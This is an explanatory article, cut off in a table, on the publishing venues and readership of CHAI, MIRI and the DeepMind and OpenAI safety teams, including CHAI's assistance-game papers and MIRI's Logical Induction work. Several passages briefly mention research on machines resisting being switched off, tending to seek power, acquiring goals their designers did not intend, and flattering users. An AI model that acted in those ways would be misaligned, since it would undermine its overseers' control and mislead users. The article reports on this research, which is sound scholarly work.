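# Where CHAI, MIRI and the DeepMind and OpenAI safety teams published, and who read them

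## The four research groups and how AI research is published

AI alignment is research on how to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do what people want and stay under human control as they grow more capable. Until the mid-2010s, few people worked on it full-time, and most of them were outside universities. Between 2016 and 2020, four groups produced much of the technical work: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley; and the safety teams at two large AI laboratories, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco.

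CHAI sent most of its papers to selective AI conferences. MIRI wrote technical reports and forum posts, and from 2018 kept most of its results internal. The DeepMind and OpenAI safety teams posted papers online and presented some at conferences. These habits plausibly affected who read the work, how seriously other researchers took it and who applied to join, but this is hard to show because the groups also differed in employer, funding, size and subject.

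### The groups

CHAI opened in August 2016 as a research centre at UC Berkeley, a public university. Its director, Stuart Russell, is a computer scientist there and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook. Most of the launch money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that also funded MIRI and OpenAI. It gave $5,555,550 over five years, according to its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). Russell already had smaller sums from the Future of Life Institute, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust, and he estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) counted 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers (some 25 of them PhD students) and a staff of 5, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. The centre's main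 idea is that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and should treat their behaviour as evidence of it. Its formal version is the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it does not fully know. CHAI's members also write on many other subjects, including causality, robotics and cognitive science.

MIRI, the oldest of the four, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for several years mainly explained the risks of advanced AI to the public. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. It is a nonprofit that depends on donations, and Open Philanthropy, which reviewed it in 2016, described it as "not a part of mainstream academia". MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 and then $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its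 budget. In December 2019 MIRI (2019) estimated its spending for the year at around $6 million and expected its research team to reach 20 people in February 2020. Its main programme in 2016, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical. One typical question was how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has no time to prove. Later work included a good deal of programming in Haskell, a language with close ties to formal logic.

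DeepMind is a company founded in 2010 by Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman and bought by Google in 2014. Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind*, a secondary source, gives an undated figure of around 700 people. The safety team was a small part of the company, but its exact size is unclear. Business Insider reported that three research scientists, Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega, had joined an "AI safety group", but it could not establish when the group had started and did not give the total number of members. Leike said he was working on how to design or learn a good objective for a machine, and how to avoid degenerate solutions that satisfy the objective.

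OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. In 2019 it created a company that capped investors' returns and was controlled by the nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years. The grant came with a board seat for Open Philanthropy's director, who was to share oversight of safety and governance, but Good Ventures noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing AI research in general. At the time of Wiblin's interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), OpenAI had about 55 staff. Its safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, and a third person was due to join within weeks. Amodei favoured practical problems that researchers could test on existing systems, hoping that the solutions would extend to stronger ones.

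Some people, money and papers belonged to more than one of the four groups, and any comparison has to allow for this overlap. Russell sat on MIRI's advisory board. Amodei and Christiano were among the technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. Andrew Critch became CHAI's first research scientist in 2018, after being on leave from MIRI to help launch the center, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

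### From draft to proceedings

Machine learning researchers publish mainly in the proceedings of annual conferences, whereas in most sciences journal articles matter most. The best-known conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The audience at NeurIPS grew from 5,231 participants in 2016 to 13,000 in 2019 and 22,011 in 2020, when the meeting took place online (NeurIPS, 2020).

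AI researchers often make a paper public before any reviewer has read it. They upload it as a preprint to arXiv, a free online archive, where it usually appears within days. arXiv's moderators check that a paper is scholarly and on a suitable topic, but they do not judge whether it is correct. The researchers then submit a version without their names to a conference by a fixed deadline. Others upload the paper only after a conference has accepted it.

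The conference organisers first remove papers that break the rules, for example by exceeding the page limit or naming the authors. They may also reject weak papers without full review, which is known as desk rejection. Software helps match the remaining papers to reviewers by subject. The reviewers are other researchers, who write reports and scores, and the authors can usually respond. An area chair weighs the reports and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs oversee the area chairs, about seven each at NeurIPS in 2020, according to NeurIPS's *AC SAC Guidelines* (2020). The program chairs, who rank above them, settle the final list. Accepted papers go into the proceedings, and the authors present them as posters or talks.

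According to the trade publication Synced (2020), authors registered 12,115 abstracts for NeurIPS 2020 but submitted only 9,467 full papers. Withdrawals and rule violations removed 184 of these, and desk rejection another 11 percent, which left 8,186 for the reviewers. The conference accepted 1,903 papers, which was 20.1 percent of full submissions and about 23 percent of the papers that reached reviewers (NeurIPS's own fact sheet lists 1,898 acceptances). ICLR 2020 was a little less selective, accepting 687 of 2,594 papers, or 26.5 percent (Synced, *ICLR 2020 Accepted Papers Announced*, 2019).

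A selective conference doesn't necessarily check papers carefully. For its 2019 conference, NeurIPS reported 6,743 submissions and more than 20,000 reviews by more than 4,500 reviewers, or about three reviews per paper and between four and five per reviewer. The following year, some authors complained that their reviews contained nothing useful (Analytics India Magazine, 2020). Acceptance at NeurIPS means that a few researchers, probably not alignment specialists, found a paper sound and interesting by the standards of machine learning, so it is weak evidence that the paper helps make AI safe.

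The review process probably also affects what people write. Most reviewers at a large conference have no particular interest in alignment, so a paper on the subject does better if it has a formal model, a theorem or an experiment that they know how to assess. This is useful discipline for an author who wants to reach machine learning researchers, but it can be a reason to publish elsewhere if the problem does not yet have a clear formal statement.

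### The main forms of publication

The times in the table below are typical. The last column describes custom in computer science departments, which is not a fixed rule anywhere and varies between hiring committees.

| Form | Who checks it | How long it takes | Who usually reads it | What it counts for in academic hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | About three reviewers and an area chair | Around six months | Machine learning researchers and students, in universities and companies | The most, if the conference is selective |
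| Workshop paper | Workshop organisers and a few reviewers, usually more lightly | One to three months | Specialists who attend the workshop | A little, mainly for students |
| Journal article | An editor and two or three referees, often over several rounds | Several months to two years or more | Specialists in the journal's subject | A good deal; the most in mathematics, philosophy and psychology |
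| Preprint | Archive moderators, for topic and form only | Days | Researchers who follow new work, and some journalists | Little by itself, though its citations can help |
| Technical report | The organisation that issues it | As long as the organisation chooses | People who already follow the organisation | Little, unless other researchers cite it widely |
| Forum post | Nobody beforehand; readers comment and vote afterwards | Immediate | The AI safety community on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Almost nothing |

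NeurIPS 2020 took about six months from its submission deadline in early June to the conference in December. A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, and NeurIPS had 60 of them that year. A "NeurIPS workshop paper" has passed a very different review from a "NeurIPS paper", though the names sound alike.

Russell's report illustrates the last column. It lists the publications, citations and h-index (the largest number h for which a person has h papers with at least h citations each) of CHAI's former students. Rohin Shah has 7 publications and 72 citations. According to his entry, these figures exclude more than 100 issues of his *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of new research that went to over 1,700 subscribers. The newsletter may have mattered more to readers in the field than several of the papers, but the usual academic measures did not count it.

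A PhD student at CHAI who hoped for a university post needed conference papers, whatever the centre's wider aims were. MIRI's researchers did not need them unless they planned to return to academia. Company researchers did not depend on a tenure committee for their salaries, but a conference record still helped them change jobs. Some of the difference in where the groups published may therefore reflect who employed the researchers more than any view about how best to spread ideas.

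### One text at several stages

A preprint and a conference paper are often the same text published at different dates. "The Off-Switch Game", a CHAI paper on whether a machine would let a person turn it off, appeared on arXiv on 24 November 2016. It was then presented at a workshop of the AAAI conference in early 2017 and published that year in the proceedings of IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. A count of CHAI's output would have included it as a preprint at the end of 2016 and as a conference paper a year later.

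OpenAI's work went through the same stages. Its paper on the language model GPT-3, which was not a safety paper, appeared on arXiv in May 2020 and shared the best paper award at NeurIPS that December. Most people interested in it had read it long before the reviewers made their decision.

The laboratories and CHAI both used arXiv and conferences, so "preprints versus conferences" is a poor description of how they differed. It is more useful to compare what share of each group's papers passed peer review and how many the group never submitted anywhere. This comparison needs care, because a paper with no venue may have failed review, may still be waiting for it, or may never have been meant for it. Russell's 2020 list includes papers still under review, among them one on reward learning that appeared at NeurIPS a few months later.

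A result can also begin at one group and be published from another. Critch's theorem on how two programs with limited computing power can cooperate began as a conjecture at MIRI. According to Russell, it was hard to formalise there to the standard that peer review demands. Critch first worked out the formal version at MIRI and took it through review at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. The paper is on CHAI's list, though MIRI deserves a large part of the credit.

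### What the evidence can show

Five kinds of evidence help show whether these differences mattered. Publication lists are the most direct record of where a group sent its work, and therefore of the readers it hoped to reach, but they do not show who read it. They also vary in what they include, so their length is a bad measure of how much alignment research a group did. The appendix to Russell's report opens with a paper on leader election in computer networks by Joseph Halpern, a CHAI investigator at Cornell, and CHAI's *Research* page lists radio interviews beside conference papers.

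Counts of papers and citations come closer to measuring readership, at least among people who write papers. They leave out other readers, such as an engineer who changes jobs because of a forum post. Older papers and papers on crowded subjects tend to collect more citations, and some citations are criticisms or courtesies, so a high count is only indirect evidence of credibility. One way to count joint papers is fractional credit, which divides a paper and its citations equally among the organisations associated with it.

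Comparing papers by different groups on the same problem rules out topic as the reason for a difference in citations. It also shows how the intended audience affected the writing, including which terms the authors defined, what they assumed, and whether they offered a proof or an experiment. But a handful of papers cannot represent four groups over five years, and differences in the authors' reputations may still affect citations.

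The best evidence of credibility is what people said when asked, in funders' evaluations and surveys of researchers. The results depend heavily on who was asked. For its review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy consulted academics and its own advisers, two of whom made up OpenAI's safety team a year later. The two groups would not necessarily want the same things from a paper. A survey of machine learning researchers in general would measure credibility with yet another audience.

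Career records show where students and staff came from and where they went, much as publication lists show where papers appeared, but they usually don't include the reasons. Someone may join a group because of a paper, a course, a friend, the salary or the city. If CHAI's students went on to faculty posts, conference papers very likely helped, but so did a Berkeley doctorate and well-known supervisors. The records are more informative when people also explain their choices, but these explanations often come years later and from those who stayed in the field.

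## CHAI's papers: which conferences, and which readers

In his 2020 report, Russell wrote that CHAI had aimed most of its research papers at the most selective conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics. He named six: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, IJCAI, UAI (Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence) and HRI (Human-Robot Interaction). CHAI chose them to reach the people who built AI systems. Nearly everyone who did so worked within what Russell called the standard model of AI, in which a system pursues a fixed objective that its designer has written down. He wanted to persuade them to replace it with machines that are uncertain about what people want. He believed that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored", and that the new model would otherwise stay inside "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community".

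CHAI also explicitly aimed to build legitimacy for AI safety research. Its members would say openly, in papers and talks, that they wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Russell expected this to make it easier for other researchers to take up the subject, publish on it and apply for grants. This is plausible, because a student's paper on alignment has a better chance of acceptance if the reviewers have seen the subject before and there are accepted papers to cite. CHAI also wrote joint papers with other AI groups, and it describes such collaboration as key to bringing its views into mainstream research. Russell believed that the conference papers had helped to make AI safety a respectable field, but he gave no measurement of this.

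### Counting the publication list

It is easier to check where the papers were published than who read them. The appendix to the 2020 report lists 183 entries from the centre's first four years. The count below includes each entry once, under the venue Russell listed for it. Papers from workshops attached to a conference count as workshop papers, and papers marked as submitted or under review count as preprints.

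The last column separates out three senior researchers with large research programmes of their own: Joseph Halpern at Cornell, who works on causality and game theory; Thomas Griffiths at Princeton, a cognitive scientist; and Michael Wellman at Michigan, who applies game theory to markets and security.

| Venue | Field | Entries | With Halpern, Griffiths or Wellman as an author |
|---|---|---|---|
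| AAAI | AI in general | 13 | 9 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 8 | 1 |
| HRI | Human-robot interaction | 8 | 0 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 7 | 2 |
| CogSci | Cognitive science | 7 | 7 |
| RSS (Robotics: Science and Systems) | Robotics | 6 | 0 |
| ICRA (Robotics and Automation) | Robotics | 6 | 0 |
| AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) | Ethics and policy | 6 | 0 |
| AAMAS (Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems) | Interacting agents | 6 | 4 |
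| ICLR | Machine learning | 5 | 0 |
| IJCAI | AI in general | 5 | 0 |
| IROS (Intelligent Robots and Systems) | Robotics | 5 | 0 |
| UAI | Reasoning under uncertainty | 4 | 3 |
| Other conferences | Various | 21 | 8 |
| Journals | Various | 38 | 30 |
| Preprints and papers under review | Various | 22 | 8 |
| Workshops | Mostly machine learning | 9 | 1 |
| Books, a magazine article and a patent application | Various | 7 | 3 |
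| Total | | 183 | 76 |

The figures for the main conferences are probably a little high, because the printed labels are not entirely reliable. Two of the AAAI entries link to the site of a symposium on causality rather than the main proceedings, so a stricter count would give 11. In a clearer case from a later report, Russell listed "The Expertise Problem" in 2023 as a NeurIPS 2022 conference paper, but elsewhere in the same document as a prize-winner at a NeurIPS workshop.

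The six conferences that Russell named account for 37 of the 183 entries, or about 20 percent. Adding AAAI, AAMAS, RSS, ICRA and IROS, which are also large mainstream conferences, brings the total to 73, or 40 percent. Neither count is a majority, so "most of our research papers" does not describe the full list. Some of the preprints may have been submitted to these conferences and rejected, but a publication list doesn't include rejections. One paper on comparing reward functions, written with Shane Legg and Jan Leike of DeepMind, was under review for NeurIPS in 2020, and Russell later listed it at ICLR 2021.

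The claim is much more accurate for the work that CHAI considered central. In the body of the 2020 report, Russell picked out the centre's main outputs, leaving aside the branches at Michigan and Cornell. Apart from books, these include 20 papers and research reports, of which 14 appeared at the six named conferences: five at NeurIPS, two each at ICML, ICLR, IJCAI and HRI, and one at UAI. None appeared at AAAI. Russell may have favoured papers from prestigious venues, so 70 percent may be too high. Still, the gap between 70 and 20 percent is large, partly because of who is on the longer list.

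Halpern, Griffiths and Wellman are named on 76 entries, only six of which appeared at the named conferences. Without those 76, the conferences' share rises from 20 to 29 percent. It goes no higher because CHAI's other researchers had 17 papers at RSS, ICRA and IROS, another 22 that were preprints, under review or at workshops, and some work elsewhere. Halpern, Griffiths and Wellman account for 30 of the 38 journal articles, as one would expect in economics, philosophy and psychology, where journals matter more. Halpern wrote about when one event causes another, Wellman about auctions and market manipulation, and Griffiths about why people make the mistakes they do. Some of this is relevant to alignment, because a machine that treats human behaviour as evidence of what people want needs a good account of human error, and Griffiths wrote several papers with CHAI's roboticists. But most of the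 76 would probably have been written without CHAI.

AAAI is the most frequent venue on the list, but nine of its 13 papers come from these three researchers: four from Halpern, three from Wellman and two from Griffiths. Smitha Milli, who also worked on CHAI's reward-design papers, was first author of one of the two with Griffiths. Russell co-wrote two others, on training several agents together and on learning causal structure. The last two are about planning and missing data. Judging by their titles, none of the 13 is about assistance games, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, who introduced the assistance game with Russell, wrote none of them. AAAI therefore played almost no part in CHAI's alignment work, even though it ranks first by number of papers.

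### The assistance-game papers

CHAI's central series of papers began at NeurIPS in 2016. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the assistance game under its original name. The paper starts from inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a person's reward function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, from their behaviour. This method has two flaws as a solution to alignment. The first is that a robot that adopts a person's reward function as its own will want coffee in the morning, when it ought to want the person to have coffee. Giving the robot the permanent goal of serving the person's reward easily fixes this. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes people act as efficiently as they would if no robot were there, which rules out teaching the robot.

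"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game with two players, a human and a robot. At each step both see the state of the world, choose an action and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which only the human knows. The robot begins with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. Because the two share a reward, the human benefits from teaching the robot and the robot benefits from learning, so the designer does not have to program either behaviour.

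In a small example from the paper, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person very slightly prefers paperclips. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot began by treating all values of θ as equally likely, it now infers that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to the person, for a total of 47.84.

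The person can do better by making one of each, although this choice alone is worth 0.04 less. If the robot takes it to mean that the person is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, and the total rises to 51. By the same arithmetic, a person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. In that range, the choice that would be best if the person were acting alone is the wrong one, and a robot that expects it will misread the person.

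Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the game can be turned into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single planner who is uncertain about the state of the world. Researchers already had algorithms for solving POMDPs. The number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ. The robot can therefore act optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ, without the whole history of play. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that this result describes the best the pair could do if they agreed on a plan before the human learned θ, which a real person and robot usually can't do.

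In another experiment, a robot learned which parts of a grid were valuable by watching a demonstrator. When the demonstrator took the most efficient route, the robot learned little beyond where the highest reward was. It estimated the rewards across the whole grid more accurately when the demonstrator visited both areas of high reward.

The paper therefore gave reviewers a definition, a theorem, an algorithm and an experiment to judge. Its introduction opens with a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener about machines with the wrong purpose, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the future of AI and humanity. The same passage also mentions self-driving cars and personal assistants, so a reviewer with no interest in Bostrom still had a reason to accept the paper.

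"Inverse Reward Design", by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and others, followed at NeurIPS in 2017. It deals with reward functions that the designer may have got wrong. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the method takes in the designer's reward function, the problem the designer wrote it for, and a set of candidate true reward functions. The robot can then consider which candidates would have led a sensible designer to write this function. Candidates that agree in the intended setting but differ elsewhere all remain possible. Suppose a designer scores a vehicle for crossing grass and gravel and never thinks of lava. The score is good evidence about grass and gravel but very poor evidence about lava, so a vehicle that comes across lava should go round it. In experiments, the method reduced the harm from badly specified rewards.

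The same survey, published two years after the NeurIPS paper, summarises the assistance game in its section on reward learning. This is slight evidence that CHAI was reaching readers who were not looking for safety research, though surveys this broad mention many papers.

One obstacle was the amount of computation needed. In the POMDP version of the game, each of the planner's actions combines an action for the robot with a rule for what the human would do under every possible value of θ. If the human has |A^H| actions, the robot has |A^R| and there are |Θ| possible values of θ, the planner has to consider |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| combinations at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a person and a robot making a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. At each step, each of them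 adds one ingredient or nothing, so each has four actions. There are 64 combinations if there are two possible recipes, and more than four million if there are ten.

Their solution, presented at ICML in 2018, uses the fact that the human already knows θ. For any plan the robot might follow, the algorithm can work out the human's best response and discard the other rules. The planner then considers only the robot's four actions, however many recipes there are. They proved that this does not reduce the solution's quality and measured speedups of several orders of magnitude for exact methods.

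The same change let Malik and colleagues drop the assumption that people always choose the best action. They could use any model in which the probability of an action depends on Q, its expected value to the human. The most common is the Boltzmann model, in which this probability is proportional to exp(βQ). Someone with a large β nearly always chooses well, and someone with β = 0 acts at random. In the larger games they could now solve, the simulated human sometimes took a worse action because it was a clearer signal, and the robot learned faster as a result. The paper begins with the danger of capable machines pursuing the wrong goal, but it contributes a faster planning algorithm, which a reader could value without sharing that concern.

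The fourth paper, "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World", appeared at ICLR in 2019, with Rohin Shah as first author. It shows that a machine can learn something about what people want before it sees anyone act, because people have already shaped the world it finds. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have taken care to walk around it. Russell thought this justified the rule of thumb that doing nothing is reasonably safe, and provided a formal basis for impact measures, which penalise a machine for changing the world too much. CHAI's paper on whether a machine would let someone switch it off, part of the same line of work, appeared at IJCAI in 2017.

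These papers build on one another, which is probably the best argument for CHAI's strategy. Later authors could extend, speed up or criticise a definition that reviewers had accepted in 2016, and each extension could be judged as ordinary technical work.

### Robotics conferences

CHAI published more at robotics conferences than at the three big machine learning ones. The appendix lists 28 robotics conference papers, compared with 20 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together. The 28 are the 25 at HRI, RSS, ICRA and IROS, and one each at ISRR (the International Symposium on Robotics Research) and two smaller meetings. Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, wrote or co-wrote all 28. CHAI therefore reached robotics readers through one investigator and her students, and it is hard to say how much of this was the centre's strategy and how much was Dragan publishing in her own field.

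The robotics work considered how real people behave. In the first assistance-game paper, the human is a player in a mathematical game who always makes the best move. Someone who hands a cup to a robot or pushes its arm out of the way does not behave like this, and researchers at HRI expect to see tests on real users. At ISRR in 2017, CHAI's members presented a version of the game in which the human teaches deliberately and the robot takes this into account when it interprets what the human does. The paper came second for the symposium's award for speculative ideas.

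"LESS is More", by Andreea Bobu and others, won the award for best technical paper at HRI in 2020. It addresses a flaw in the Boltzmann model of human choice. If someone can walk round a table to the left or the right, and both ways are equally good, the model gives each a probability of one half. But if the left-hand way is described as three routes that differ by a centimetre, the model gives each of the four options a quarter, and so predicts that the person will go left three times out of four, even though nothing about the person has changed. This matters for robots because the possible movements of an arm or a body form a continuum, full of near-copies. Bobu and her colleagues replaced the Boltzmann model with one that accounts for how similar the options are, so that near-copies share their probability. The new model explained people's behaviour better in a user study, and they then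 tested it on a robot arm that learned from people's demonstrations.

An error of this kind would also mislead a much more capable machine that was trying to learn what people want. Russell makes this connection by listing the paper among the first assistance games with real humans, who turned out to be more complicated than the simple models allowed. The abstract does not mention long-term risk, and much of the robotics work probably doesn't either. Of the 28 titles, only the ISRR paper's contains the words "value alignment". Others are about handing over objects, courteous self-driving cars and the timing of a robot's movements. Robotics readers saw CHAI's methods, but many may not have learned why the centre existed.

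### Books, a newsletter and workshops

Russell made the argument about risk most fully in *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers published in October 2019. He wanted it to inform the public without sensationalism and to start converting AI researchers by placing safety at the centre of their own tradition. Newspapers including the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* reviewed it or printed extracts. Russell also quoted praise from three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. One of them, Judea Pearl, wrote that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". Pearl's praise is good evidence that a leading scientist took the argument seriously, but weaker evidence of outside opinion, because he co-wrote two papers on CHAI's publication list.

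Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, may matter more in the long run than the conference papers. It was in use at almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries. The fourth edition, from 2020, describes the risks of the standard model and the principles of the new one, and includes most of the technical material from CHAI's main papers. Many undergraduates, very few of whom read the NeurIPS proceedings, would now find the assistance game in their set text. Russell could include this material without a conference committee's approval because he co-wrote the book, an advantage the other three groups had no way to match.

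CHAI also wrote for the safety community, though it wanted to reach readers outside it too. By 2020 a team of 12 people was producing Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* in English and Mandarin, and had summarised almost 1,500 technical papers. The team also posted it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which MIRI's researchers used too. The newsletter had about 1,700 subscribers, far fewer than the number of people at NeurIPS, but they had signed up for news about alignment, whereas most people at NeurIPS did not stop at any given poster.

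Workshops served both sets of readers. Hadfield-Menell organised meetings on reliable and aligned AI at NeurIPS in 2016 and 2018 and at ICML in 2017, where alignment researchers could present work that was not ready for full review. CHAI's own annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it took place online. Just over half of the 2020 participants said it had led them to make significant changes to their work. CHAI invited people recommended by earlier participants, so the guests were already inclined to listen.

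### The pull towards near-term problems

An obvious objection is that conference reviewers reward results they can check now, so researchers who depend on them may drift towards problems that current robots and algorithms have, and away from problems that only much more capable machines would raise. If they did, after a few years CHAI would have many accepted papers but rather little new knowledge about how to control advanced AI.

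CHAI's record gives the objection some support. Its most direct treatment of existential risk in this period, "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety", came out as a preprint. In it, Andrew Critch and David Krueger related 29 areas of AI research to human survival. Embedded agency, the problem of how a machine should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about, appears in the 2020 report mainly as future work. Russell considered it necessary for a complete theory of beneficial AI, cited MIRI's work on it and hoped to collaborate. CHAI had therefore made the least progress on a foundational question that conferences were poorly suited to reward.

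Russell answers that practical success is part of the plan. He thought AI researchers were unlikely to give up the standard model until they saw convincing evidence that the new one could replace it in practice. He therefore wanted systems that worked better because they were uncertain about people's preferences, and suggested recommender systems, digital assistants, household robots and financial advisers. He also thought the control problem was already partly here, because he saw social media algorithms that maximise engagement as machines pursuing a fixed objective at people's expense. CHAI's policy of stating its motives openly was meant to keep the larger purpose in view.

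This is a fair answer for the assistance-game papers. Uncertainty about θ works the same way whether the machine is making soup or running a company, and a faster algorithm or a better model of human error helps in both cases. The answer is less convincing for many of the robotics papers, because their results may apply only to robots. It also doesn't help someone whose problem has no present-day version to test.

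Later events suggest that reviewers were less hostile to long-term questions than the objection implies. Russell's 2022 report includes "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power", by Alexander Turner and others, which NeurIPS selected as a spotlight paper in 2021. The paper uses theorems to address one of the oldest worries about advanced AI, that machines pursuing almost any goal would tend to gain power. The conferences may favour formally stated questions more than near-term ones.

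### Venues after 2020

CHAI kept the strategy, and the 2022 report repeats the passage about mainstream conferences word for word. The report gives a total of 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. Its lists include 25 at the main meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, compared with 20 in the previous four years. Part of the increase comes from a wider range of subjects and authors. One of the ICLR papers, for example, introduced a general test of knowledge for language models. "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning", which argues directly for assistance games, appeared at a NeurIPS workshop and won a best paper award there.

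According to Russell, CHAI's students published 32 papers in the year to April 2023. The best known, published at ICML, described a simple strategy that beats superhuman Go programs but would not fool a human player. ChatGPT was released that same year, and the centre was turning towards large language models and regulation.

Most of the venues CHAI names in its more recent news are from 2024. They include ICML, for a paper on combining feedback from people who disagree; three NeurIPS workshops, on subjects such as trustworthy agents and language models that flatter their users; and a workshop at a computational linguistics conference. *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published an essay on AI and care by Brian Christian, a writer affiliated with the centre. The news items are undated and mention no conference from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear from them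 whether CHAI still sends most of its central work to the main conferences or now relies more on workshops.

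## MIRI's reports, forum posts and unpublished research

CHAI wanted to change how AI researchers everywhere thought about their work, but by 2018 MIRI had a narrower aim. In *2018 Update* (2018), written with help from several colleagues, MIRI's executive director Nate Soares said that MIRI was trying to make direct progress on the core problems of alignment, and that this was a better use of its time than persuading the field of machine learning. MIRI's public work mostly appeared where the few people already interested in these problems would find it.

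### Reports, preprints and posts

MIRI published its first research agenda itself in 2014, as a technical report. Over the next few years its researchers also posted papers on arXiv and presented some at workshops. MIRI's paper on corrigibility appeared at an AAAI workshop in 2015, and Jessica Taylor presented "quantilizers" at another in 2016. These are machines that choose at random from the top few percent of their options instead of always taking the best one. The option that scores best is also the most likely to exploit a mistake in the machine's goal, so a machine that rarely takes it should be safer.

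By 2018 MIRI published its public research mainly as forum posts. In its review of that year it listed about 30 pieces, nearly all of them posts. Many were short treatments of one question. Scott Garrabrant, who led the Agent Foundations work, thought the largest public result on decision theory was a post about a prisoner's dilemma in which each player must pay to model the other. Longer works also began as posts. Demski and Garrabrant turned a series of posts from 2018 into a preprint, *Embedded Agency* (2019). "Risks from Learned Optimization", on how a trained system might acquire goals that its designers did not intend, came out in instalments on the Alignment Forum in 2019, with a complete PDF due alongside the last one.

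The Alignment Forum dates from 2018. In an announcement quoted in a wiki entry (Pablo, 2022), its founders wrote that twenty years earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that they now expected an online forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. People connected with MIRI took first or joint first place in three of the first four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize. MIRI's work was clearly well regarded by the people who read and judged alignment posts, though they were a small and sympathetic audience.

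### The route of "Logical Induction"

MIRI's best-known technical result of these years, published through more conventional channels, concerns a gap in probability theory. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly put the chance of a 7 at 10 percent, which the laws do not allow.

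*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed treating probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement φ has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the reasoner will buy or sell shares in φ at the price P_n(φ), which is also its probability for φ, while a theorem prover slowly adds to the list of proved statements. A trader is any trading strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly (in time polynomial in n). It exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader can exploit it, and the paper's main theorem is that a computer program can meet this standard.

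Many other good properties follow. If the price of φ swung between 30 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 30 and selling at 60, so the price must settle down. If the reasoner kept pricing claims that some distant digit of π is a 7 at 20 cents, a trader could profit by selling them, so in the long run the price must approach 10 cents, assuming nobody has a quick way to guess the digits.

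MIRI released the paper as a preprint in September 2016. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, later recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result wasn't dangerous before releasing it. A short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), appeared in the proceedings of TARK (Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge), a small conference for computer scientists, economists and philosophers. This version left out the proofs for lack of space and referred readers to the preprint.

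They also presented the result differently. The new title names an old problem in philosophy, and the introduction begins with the Riemann hypothesis and does not mention AI. They list twelve properties that good reasoning about mathematics should have, many of them proposed by earlier philosophers and logicians, and state that logical inductors have all twelve. A reviewer could judge this claim without knowing anything about alignment. CHAI's authors made similar adjustments for NeurIPS but usually kept a sentence or two about the dangers of advanced AI.

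### Papers that passed peer review

At least eight papers by MIRI's staff or associates passed peer review at academic venues between 2016 and 2020.

| Year | Paper | Author connected with MIRI | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" | Taylor, Fallenstein | UAI |
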